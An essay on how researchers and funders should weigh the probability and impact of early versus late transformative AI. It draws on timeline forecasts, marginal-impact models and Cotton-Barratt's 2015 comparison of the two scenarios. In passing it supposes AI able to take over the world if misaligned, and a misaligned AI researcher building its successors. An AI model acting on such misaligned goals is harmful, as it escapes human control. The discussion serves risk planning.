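# Weighing probability against impact when planning for AI that may arrive early or late

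## The planning problem and the AI forecasts behind it

Anyone whose work on artificial intelligence has to be useful before, during or soon after the arrival of far more powerful systems has to plan without knowing when that will be. This includes researchers, officials, funders choosing grants and students choosing degrees. Writers in the field use the term transformative AI for AI that changes the world on the scale of a whole civilisation. In late 2026, informed estimates of when it will arrive run from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. A project that would do a great deal of good under one of those dates may do nothing under another, so planners need to judge both how likely each date is and how much their own work would matter if transformative AI arrived then. They may find that they should put most of their effort into preparing for a date other than the one they expect.

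Suppose a policy analyst has two offers. One is a job in a government office that writes emergency rules for AI companies, where her work would start to help within two years. The other is a doctorate followed by several years building a research group, which would help little for about eight years but might then help a lot. A project's payoff time is the delay between starting it and its first useful effect. If transformative AI arrives in three years, the doctorate would help too late, but if it arrives in fifteen, the emergency rules may be long obsolete and the research group may matter more.

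Her timeline is a probability distribution that spreads 100% of her confidence over the years in which AI might reach some stated milestone. She can divide it into scenarios. Each scenario combines a range of dates (early, middle or late) with what the world would be like if AI arrived then, and its probability is the share of her confidence that falls in that range. The definition includes the state of the world because that depends so much on the date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI in 2028 would probably arrive under the current US president and among today's leading companies, while 2035 is two presidential terms later. He adds that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote.

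The impact that matters for a choice is marginal impact, which is how much one more unit of effort, such as another year of the analyst's work, changes the outcome. Her leverage in a scenario is the marginal impact she can expect from a given kind of work if that scenario is the real one. To get the expected value of an option, she multiplies its value in each scenario by the scenario's probability and adds up the results.

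Suppose she gives early AI a 30% chance and late AI 70%. A year of work aimed at early AI is worth 10 units if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. A year aimed at late AI is worth 3 units if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. The units can stand for whatever she cares about, such as a small cut in the chance of a catastrophe.

- Work aimed at early AI: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.0
- Work aimed at late AI: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

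She should spend her next year on the early scenario, although she thinks that scenario probably won't happen and the year's work will probably achieve nothing. With these probabilities, early work has the higher expected value whenever its leverage is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times that of late work. The arithmetic doesn't favour early AI as such. If the numbers were swapped, she should choose the doctorate, even though late AI would then be just as unlikely as early AI is here. Real cases are messier, since work aimed at one date usually keeps some value at another and the tenth year of effort seldom achieves as much as the first.

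### Why one date misleads

An analyst who asks an expert for a single year and plans around it loses sight of how uncertain the expert is. Ord's Forethought essay illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Kokotajlo publishes his full probability distribution. The version Ord used, from earlier in 2026, concerns AI that at least equals the top human experts at practically every cognitive task. It peaks in 2028, the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. Most of the probability lies in a long tail after 2028. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

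Ord also breaks the forecast down by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term (ending in January 2029), 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms combined. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo thought had about a one-in-three chance of happening.

If the analyst hears only the median, 2030, she drops the doctorate at once, because it would not benefit her until around 2034. The full distribution would show her a chance of between 24% and 37% that AI of this kind arrives after that. She could then consider whether the benefit is large enough to justify the doctorate despite those poor odds.

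A forecast that gives a single year is also easy to misunderstand. Ord observes that most people hear "four years" as roughly three to five, and feel entitled to complain once the year has passed. He would rather policymakers thought that AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it arrives outside even this range.

### The case for a broad distribution

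Ord's own distribution is wider than Kokotajlo's, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He also uses a different milestone, AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were misaligned with human ones. He admits that this threshold is loose, but prefers it because most plans would have to have their effect before AI reaches it.

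Ord's argument for a broad distribution, in the Forethought essay, starts from the persistent disagreement among well-informed people. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that an equally able colleague has the better view, though that happens about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields and bring evidence that no one person is well placed to judge. Many of them hold broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI could replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were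 far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach.

None of this justifies choosing whichever credible date suits the planner. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if the chance were zero. He also doesn't think waiting helps, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are already under way.

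The argument depends on the experts answering the same question and being about equally good at answering it, and both assumptions are shaky. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked in December 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year at which respondents saw a 50% chance as 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and AI Impacts cannot say why the answers are 56 years apart, though wording and definitions may explain part of it. Some apparent disagreement between experts must therefore come from how people word the question. But if a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, researchers' views on the date are not very settled, so this is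 hardly a reason for a narrower distribution.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the skill of different groups by scoring their forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A planner could fairly shift some weight towards the groups that did better, but how much is hard to say, because 18 months of results are weak evidence about whether 2040 is a better guess than 2060.

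### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Three sets of forecasts span most of the current range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the latest views of AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*. The figures below from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, are from 26 October. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports their answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

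| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | None given separately |
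| Metaculus | First "weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests | Median 3 September 2027; range September 2026 to November 2029 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI: harder tests, including a physical one | Median 8 November 2030; range March 2028 to October 2036 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (Lee) | AGI: beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100, which experts put at 80% |

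The AI Futures dates rest heavily on one new piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of such a figure by November. Among their several extrapolations, the full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while a projection from AI company staff's own reports of how much AI multiplies their labour gives mid-2028. They wrote in haste and say the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would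 overturn the main conclusion.

Other observers read the autumn's evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised though not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees more deeply. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show much shorter tasks and much slower growth than the benchmark trends behind such forecasts. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed records, and METR's estimate is about Anthropic. The two sides are largely looking at different companies, so neither side's evidence refutes the other's.

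Metaculus users forecast whether a system will pass particular tests. According to Longterm Wiki, the "first general AI system" must pass a very hard Turing test, score highly on academic and coding exams, and be able to assemble a detailed model car, among other requirements. An AI that did most scientific research but could not assemble the car would not count. For the weaker milestone, the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance of success had already passed when the site showed it. This is possible because, under the rules in Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the date that counts is the first public description of a system that judges later find good enough, so a forecaster can believe that the qualifying system is already out. The median forecast for this milestone on Metaculus was June 2028 as recently as this June.

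The widest gap in the table reflects a real disagreement, not a difference in definitions. AI Futures Project gives up to a 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel's median date for AI that beats strong professionals at 90% of non-physical work is 2050, even though that is, if anything, a lower bar, leaving aside the panel's limit on cost. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because the panel answered about half a year before METR's estimate. The panel's forecast has also been too slow on a nearer question. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, four times out of five, tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. Lee notes that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May. That is one measurement of one preview model, and if Naam is right about benchmarks, it is weak evidence about real work.

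A planner also has to adjust for the conditions attached to these forecasts. The panel's 2050 is the median only among futures in which AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median is later than 2050. The 2027 date from Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, although they urge companies and governments to slow it. Anyone who thinks a slowdown has a fair chance should plan around a later date.

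A forecast that doesn't define AGI is of little use to a planner. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but never defines the term, and Lee objects that nobody will be able to score the prediction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, but a planner would need to know what he expects that system to be able to do.

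Ord's averaging can be applied to these newer numbers. Suppose the analyst trusts AI Futures Project and the panel's experts equally and treats their milestones as roughly the same. Taking half of a 50% chance, the middle of AI Futures' range, she assigns at least 25% to dates before 2028. Taking half of the experts' remaining 60%, she assigns at least 30% to after 2050 or never. Over half her probability then falls either within the next year or so or after mid-century, and a plan built for the early 2030s would miss both. The equal weights are arbitrary, and she may have good reason to trust one group more, but she would have to trust it a great deal more before she could ignore one end of the range.

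### When the important decisions fall

The dates so far all mark when AI reaches some capability. thezvi lists other events one might forecast, including the first large effects in the physical world and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. For someone who wants to influence the outcome, these may matter more than the day a system passes some test.

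Trevor Levin centres an essay in Multiplier on this. His default answer to "timelines to what?" is the time when people make the most important decisions about AI, and he treats those decisions as spread over many years. People have probably made some of them already, and will make others shortly before or after the first AI that poses a serious risk of human extinction. If humanity gets through that period, it will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities, and some of those decisions may be among the most important.

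Levin borrows his numbers from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views he roughly shares. On capabilities, he takes Greenblatt's position to be something like a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. For the decisions, Greenblatt endorsed a later spread in conversation:

| Period | Share of decision importance |
|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% |
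| 2029–2032 | 25% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% |
| After 2036 | 40% |

If importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point falls around the end of 2034, more than three years after the date by which automated research has a 50% chance of arriving. These rough figures predate the November forecasts, and an update towards earlier AI would presumably shift some of the importance earlier too.

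How much it would pull forward depends on whether people stay in control once powerful AI exists. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher with human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the most important decision is whether to pause first, and it comes before powerful AI exists. Someone more hopeful about control will expect many large decisions after powerful AI arrives. Greenblatt's 40% after 2036 can include futures with such later decisions as well as futures in which AI arrives late.

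In Multiplier, Levin tests the idea on a student weighing a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective, but the advantage would vanish after 2036. If the student plans for a single date, the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. When Levin uses a distribution of arrival dates instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead, and with Greenblatt's decision shares its lead is clearer. A simple version of the sum gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points for starting work at once and 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 for taking the degree first, so the degree is the better choice if it adds more than a third to the student's effectiveness. When Levin also weights each period by how much one person's work could change the decisions made in it, starting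 work at once comes out ahead.

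## Estimating how much extra effort changes the outcome

Levin's last sum depends on marginal impact, which a planner has to estimate separately for each scenario. Marginal impact is easy to confuse with how much is at stake in a scenario or how likely things are to go well in it.

The value of extra effort depends on its chance of changing the outcome as well as on the stakes, as voting shows. Some people defend voting as a form of charity because one vote, though it will almost certainly change nothing, could give the whole population a better government. "Most*, small probabilities aren't pascalian" (Lewis, 2023) reports an early estimate that one vote has a k/n chance of deciding an election with n voters, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close people expect the race to be. With a million voters, the chance is between one in a million and one in 100,000. A vote may therefore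 be worth ten times more in a tight race than in a landslide, even though the country gains as much from the better party winning in either case.

The value of an extra year of work in a scenario is the value of success there multiplied by how much the year raises the chance of success. If success matters equally whether AI arrives early or late, the two scenarios can be compared by that increase alone.

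Whether a planner should favour the scenario with the lowest chance of success depends on how the gains combine. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, distinguish the baseline chance of surviving a risk from its addressability, which is how much that chance rises for each dollar spent. When gains add up, only addressability matters. When humanity has to survive several independent risks, the baseline matters too, because the chances multiply. If the chances of surviving two such risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first by five percentage points, to 9%, gives an overall chance of 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40), while raising the second by forty points, to 80%, gives only 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80).

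Only one of the two scenarios, early or late AI, will happen, so the overall chance of a good outcome is the probability of early AI times the chance of success if it comes early, plus the same product for late AI. Raising the chance of success in the early scenario from 4% to 5% therefore improves the overall chance as much as raising it from 40% to 41%. If success within a scenario requires several things at once, such as a safe system and a government able to manage it, the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, so an extra percentage point helps more when it goes to the weaker requirement.

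Intuition is a poor guide to such problems. In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 American adults each divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks that humanity had to survive. They rightly gave more to the more addressable risks, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest baseline chances of survival. Rewording the task to stress survival did not correct the error.

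### When success follows an S-curve

One simple model links the chance of success to marginal impact. Suppose that the chance of success, p, rises with effort along an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat at the bottom, where the task is hopeless, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top, where success is almost assured. The standard curve of this shape is the logistic curve, on which each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns that into a straight line:

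ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = k × (x − x₀)

Here x is effort, x₀ is the effort at which success is as likely as failure, and k is the steepness of the curve. To find what one more unit of effort adds, we differentiate both sides with respect to x. The left side becomes the slope of p divided by p(1 − p), and the right side becomes k. The slope, which is the marginal impact of effort, is therefore k × p(1 − p).

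| Chance of success now | p(1 − p) | Gain from one more unit if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 percentage points |

Extra effort raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%. Between 10% and 90%, the effect varies by at most a factor of 2.8, so it makes little difference whether a planner's estimate is 30% or 60%. The curve is also symmetrical. Extra effort achieves the same amount at 10% as at 90%, so pessimism about a scenario is no stronger a reason to work on it than optimism.

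Suppose a policy analyst thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. She puts the chance of success at 10% in the early scenario and 50% in the late one. If the effect of extra effort is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, early work scores 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 and late work scores 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175, about 6.5 times as much.

That result assumes k is the same in both scenarios, and there is seldom a good reason to think so. If a year of her work moved the odds seven times as far in the early scenario, perhaps because few other people would be working on it, preparing for that scenario would be the better choice. The p(1 − p) rule is a fair way to compare scenarios only when the curves are about equally steep. Otherwise, she has to estimate k as well, and k may matter more than p.

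Her 50% estimate could also reflect either of two beliefs. She may think the outcome is finely balanced, or she may think the problem is equally likely to be easy (a 99% chance of success) or hopeless (1%). In the first case p(1 − p) is 0.25, but in the second it is 0.0099 whether the problem is easy or hopeless, so her work would achieve about a twenty-fifth as much. She should calculate the slope for each possibility and then average the slopes.

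The slope describes the effect of small additions of effort. For a programme big enough to move the chance from 10% to 60%, planners need to compare the two points on the curve. Some work makes matters worse, so its marginal impact is negative and a steep curve increases the harm.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

An S-curve is little help to someone who can't say whether a problem needs a hundred years of research or a hundred thousand. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) faced this difficulty when comparing safety work for early and late AI. He used a model he had already set out in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

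In this model, a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. People solve it once they have spent D units of effort on it, and any smaller effort achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even roughly. As a rule of thumb, Cotton-Barratt means problems for which no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing D. His examples include nuclear fusion and machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it doesn't fit this description because people can estimate the cost.

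The simplest way to express such ignorance is to spread probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. If D could lie anywhere between a and b, the chance that x units of effort are enough is:

P(x) = ln(x ÷ a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

Every doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, which is why people call these logarithmic returns. The slope of this curve is 1 ÷ (x × ln(b ÷ a)). Since a and b are fixed, one more unit of effort adds an amount proportional to 1/x.

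Suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. If people put in 100 researcher-years in total, they have a 25% chance of solving it, and one more year adds about 0.11 percentage points. If they put in 1,000, the chance is 50%, and one more year adds about 0.011 points, a tenth as much.

In this formula, x is all the effort the problem will receive before people need the solution, including future effort. An extra year of work changes the outcome only if everyone else's combined work would have fallen just short of D. On this model, someone who joins a field of ten people does not make a large difference if thousands more will join before the deadline. If the deadline comes before those others join, the extra year is a much larger share of the total.

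The two models seem to give conflicting answers for this example. Judged by p(1 − p) alone, the larger effort offers the better return, because its chance of success is 50% and the smaller one's is 25%. But the S-curve measured effort in absolute units, while the second model assumes that proportional increases matter. If success follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effort, the marginal impact becomes k × p(1 − p) ÷ x, which combines the two models. With equal k, the extra year is then worth 7.5 times as much in the smaller effort, compared with ten times under the pure 1/x rule. For moderate chances of success, a tenfold difference in total effort matters far more than the difference in p.

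The 1/x pattern doesn't depend on that exact spread of probability. If people have already spent z units without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z, and the chance that the next unit solves the problem is 1 ÷ (z × ln(b ÷ z)). If difficulty instead follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, the chance is α/z, where a larger α means a thinner tail. Both formulas have z in the denominator. In a companion essay on whole research fields, Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same pattern where many separate problems vary widely in difficulty. In one of his spreadsheet models, people work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. The return after 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter of the return after 200, whereas an exact 1/x rule would give a fifth. The fit worsens as the problems run out, and between 1,000 and 2,000 units the return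 falls by a factor of only 1.4, when it should halve.

The 1/x rule is meant for planners who know little about a problem, and a planner who knows more should use that knowledge. Nobody would expect the second million dollars spent on a new vaccine to give any real chance of protecting the whole world, because manufacture and delivery alone cost billions. Global Priorities Project covers this case by noting that if part of a task is routine and certain to take 1,000 units of effort, no smaller effort can succeed. This seriously limits the rule's use for AI, because the rule gives the highest value to scenarios with the least total effort. If AI arrives too soon for the work to reach the minimum, one more year adds nothing. Because the problem may also be impossible, the planner multiplies the result by the chance that it has a solution.

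### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI

The 2015 report applies the 1/x rule to a choice between two scenarios. In the first, people have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, or by 2035. In the second, they face it 20 to 70 years out. Cotton-Barratt leaves out longer timelines because he thinks present work probably matters less for those, and he admits that the 20-year boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

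At the time, almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive late than early. He still argued for working on the risks of early AI, because only people working now can reduce them, while many people will have the chance to reduce the later ones. If each extra year of work achieves less than the one before, and more people join over time, a year of work makes more difference in the early scenario, where less work is done in total.

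He takes a second consideration from Ord, who had argued in an earlier essay that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from something else, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Work for early AI suffers less from this problem because those systems will look more like the ones researchers can already study.

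Cotton-Barratt's first model covers direct work, such as research on a technical problem. The value of a little more of it in a scenario is:

probability of the scenario × relevance of present work ÷ total effort by the time people need the solution

Relevance, the discount for nearsightedness, measures how useful work done today is compared with work done shortly before AI arrives. The value for early AI divided by the value for late AI is the product of three ratios.

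In this model, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubts that, and his second model takes the opposite extreme. Effort on each problem grows exponentially and the growth feeds on itself, so adding 1% to all the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in the total raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the total is large or small. The date of arrival therefore doesn't matter, and the comparison depends only on the probabilities and the percentage that one more unit of work adds today. If people have so far put 10 researcher-years into the early problem and 30 into the late one, another researcher-year would add 10% to the first or 3.3% to the second.

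He collected the inputs from researchers at the institute:

| Input | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 5, without discussion | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the time of need, late ÷ early | 5, without discussion | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, late ÷ early | 5, without discussion | 1 to 10 | 3 |

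The medians give:

- Direct work: 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3
- Growth: 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

An extra unit of direct work was worth about three times as much if it was aimed at early AI, although the typical respondent thought late AI more than four times as likely. Work that mainly draws in more work was worth about one and a half times as much if it was aimed at late AI.

The growth model depends on a strong assumption. If a field has done 100 researcher-years of work and will eventually do 1,000, each year of work added today has to lead to ten. Ord thought this was possible, and that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could even produce a hundred later hours. But he expected such growth to level off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and Cotton-Barratt's model doesn't include this levelling off. Cotton-Barratt says his growth assumptions are probably unrealistic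 and favour late AI. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie somewhere between them.

Each of the two results compares early with late AI for one kind of work, so the analyst can't use 3.3 and 0.66 to judge whether direct work on early AI beats recruitment for late AI. Cotton-Barratt says this comparison is less clear. He would also want a separate estimate of how good each particular opportunity is.

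Each input has at most eight estimates, all from one institute, and the respondents disagreed widely. For direct work, combining the lowest figure for every input gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. For growth, the extremes are 0.17 and 17. Perhaps no respondent held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt accepts that switching from one person's estimates to another's could turn a definite preference for early work into a definite preference for late work.

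The probability ratio looks low even for its time. Ord quotes a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, only five years after Cotton-Barratt's boundary. Those experts would presumably have given early AI a much higher probability than the 18% that a ratio of 0.22 implies. With the other medians unchanged, the growth model favours early AI once the probability of early AI passes 25%, and the direct model does once it passes about 6%.

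The assumption of logarithmic returns matters at least as much, according to the report's appendix. If the value of an extra unit of effort were inversely proportional to the square root of total effort, rather than to total effort itself, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2 and the direct model would give 1.04, practically a tie. How planners average their guesses about total effort can push the result the other way. Suppose the early problem is equally likely to attract 10 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average total is 505, which gives a marginal value of about 0.002. But an extra year is worth 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, for an average of about 0.05, roughly 25 times as much. Cotton-Barratt notes that the second calculation is the right one. Someone who is very unsure how many others will work on a problem should therefore value extra work on it more highly than the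 average forecast suggests.

He tentatively concludes that the two scenarios are of broadly similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in either can beat an ordinary one in the other. He favours a mix of separate efforts. He thinks the models "weakly suggest" more attention to early AI, and he would like better estimates of the inputs.

### The same models with present-day probabilities

The probability ratio is the easiest of the 2015 inputs to update. Counting from 2026, early AI now means arrival by 2046, and late AI means arrival in the fifty years after that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the expert panel whose median is 2050 also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Straight lines between those three points give about 41% by 2046 and 56% in the following fifty years, a ratio of roughly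 0.7. The panel's 20% chance that no such AI arrives this century affects both probabilities equally, so it cancels out of the ratio.

Other forecasts give higher ratios. Ord's median in the Forethought essay is 2038, so at least half his probability falls before 2046 and his ratio is at least 1. His breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term puts 76% before January 2037, which makes that ratio at least 3. The figures below use the 2015 medians for the other three inputs, and they are rough because the forecasts' milestones differ somewhat from "roughly human-level" AI.

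| Source of the probability ratio | Ratio, early ÷ late | Direct work | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's respondents, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | about 0.7 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Ord, 2026 | at least 1 | at least 15 | at least 3 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | at least 3 | at least 45 | at least 9 |

Both models now favour early AI, even with the slowest of the current forecasts. If anything, the 0.7 is too low, given Todd's finding that experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Kokotajlo's forecast has also moved earlier since Ord used it. In August, before the November update by Lifland and colleagues, he gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

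But the other inputs are eleven years old and have probably changed too. Ord believes people already working on AI's risks now lean strongly towards early scenarios. If so, the early problem may no longer be the one that has had less work. With a probability ratio of 0.7, the growth model favours early AI only if people have done at least 1.4 times as much work on the late problem as on the early one. If they have done equal amounts on both, the model gives 0.7 and favours late AI again.

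The result for direct work is more robust. With the same 0.7 and the earlier relevance ratio of 1.5, early AI stays ahead as long as the late problem receives at least about as much total effort before it matters as the early problem does. The late problem has decades longer to accumulate effort, so this condition would fail only if interest collapsed or most of the early work proved useless later.

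A boundary at 20 years is also too coarse for many present decisions. The analyst's two options have payoff times of about two and eight years, so both would start to help well before 2046. Suppose she compares AI in three years with AI in fifteen, keeps her probabilities of 30% and 70%, and ignores nearsightedness. Her field has done 100 units of relevant work and adds 20 a year. The total will be 160 after three years and 400 after fifteen, so the effort ratio is 2.5 instead of 10. The direct model gives (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 2.5, or about 1.1, which is nearly a tie. If the field's yearly output instead grows by 20% a year, the totals are about 173 and 1,541, and the result rises to 3.8. The two calculations differ only in her forecast of how many other people will join the work before AI arrives.

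## Whether early or late AI offers more impact

The number of other people who will work on a problem is only one of the things that make effort count for more in one scenario than in another. In a comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of it but argued that most people should still focus on early AI. He thinks early AI is fairly likely, and he also thinks that work on it has more leverage. It is more neglected, the world will have changed less by the time it arrives, and the risks are higher. Work aimed at it should also keep more of its value if AI turns out to arrive late. (He adds a psychological argument, that people work better on problems that feel close.)

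The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Mia Taylor had already questioned parts of this case in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They agree that early AI is neglected and dangerous, but they think that considering only those points leaves out several reasons to prepare for AI that arrives later.

### Crowding and growth

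If AI arrives late, governments and world leaders will probably have joined the work on its risks. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that few people now take the prospect of a sudden leap in AI seriously, which gives unusual influence to those who do.

But people who already care about the problem will also have more resources later, because they can invest their money, train successors and build on what they have learned. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, has grown by 10–25% a year. They think similar growth could plausibly continue for another ten or twenty years, though the movement might also fizzle out, drift from its values or lose its money. Over the eight years from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6.

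Ord has seen this kind of growth himself. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away much of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord believes they have together had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord did not yet know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. But both of these projects succeeded, and a planner would also need to know how many similar ones failed.

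Growth in a planner's own resources makes up for crowding only if it keeps pace with growth in everyone else's. Suppose a funder earns 10% a year on her money. If AI arrives eight years later than in the early scenario, she will have 2.1 times as much to spend. If total effort on the problem has also grown by 10% a year, each dollar will achieve 1/2.1 as much by Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule, and the two effects will cancel out. If total effort has grown by 25% a year, her larger fund will achieve only about 36% of what the original sum would have achieved in the early scenario.

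A researcher cannot save this year's labour for 2035, but she can become better at her job by then. Delaney points out that many people in the field are junior and will be far more influential if AI arrives late. Unlike a senior official, a student whose work will be worth five times as much in ten years has this reason to favour late scenarios.

### A familiar world and an unfamiliar one

Greenblatt's argument from predictability resembles Ord's earlier one about nearsightedness. If AI arrives soon, people probably already know which countries and companies would build the first very powerful systems, roughly how those systems would work, and who would be in government.

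Ord's picture of 2035 shows how much of that knowledge could go out of date. An investment bubble may have burst and brought down today's leading AI companies. US export controls may have backfired by giving China a motive and 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's largest source of chips. Increasingly capable AI may have pushed unemployment above 10%, and the public may have strong feelings about the technology. People who now warn about AI may have lost influence because so many years passed without the changes they warned of.

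Ord therefore advises planners who take late AI seriously to be more open to ideas that could not work today, since regulation that is politically impossible now may be popular in 2035. They should put less effort into plans that depend on the details of current politics. They should also be less willing to make claims that will discredit them if AI comes late, or to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments. Delaney applies the same reasoning to the current US administration. Someone who thinks this administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety rules may find it more useful to prepare for a later one.

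This unpredictability matters more for research on one particular design than for a trained researcher, a respected institute or a large fund, which can adapt to whatever happens. Levin makes this distinction in his example of the master's degree. The degree loses some value in late scenarios because more people will be at work by then, while research aimed at those scenarios also loses value because the researcher has to guess what the world will be like. Greenblatt's point is therefore a good reason not to do detailed research now for the AI of 2040, but a much weaker reason not to build up skills or institutions.

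### Whether higher risk means higher leverage

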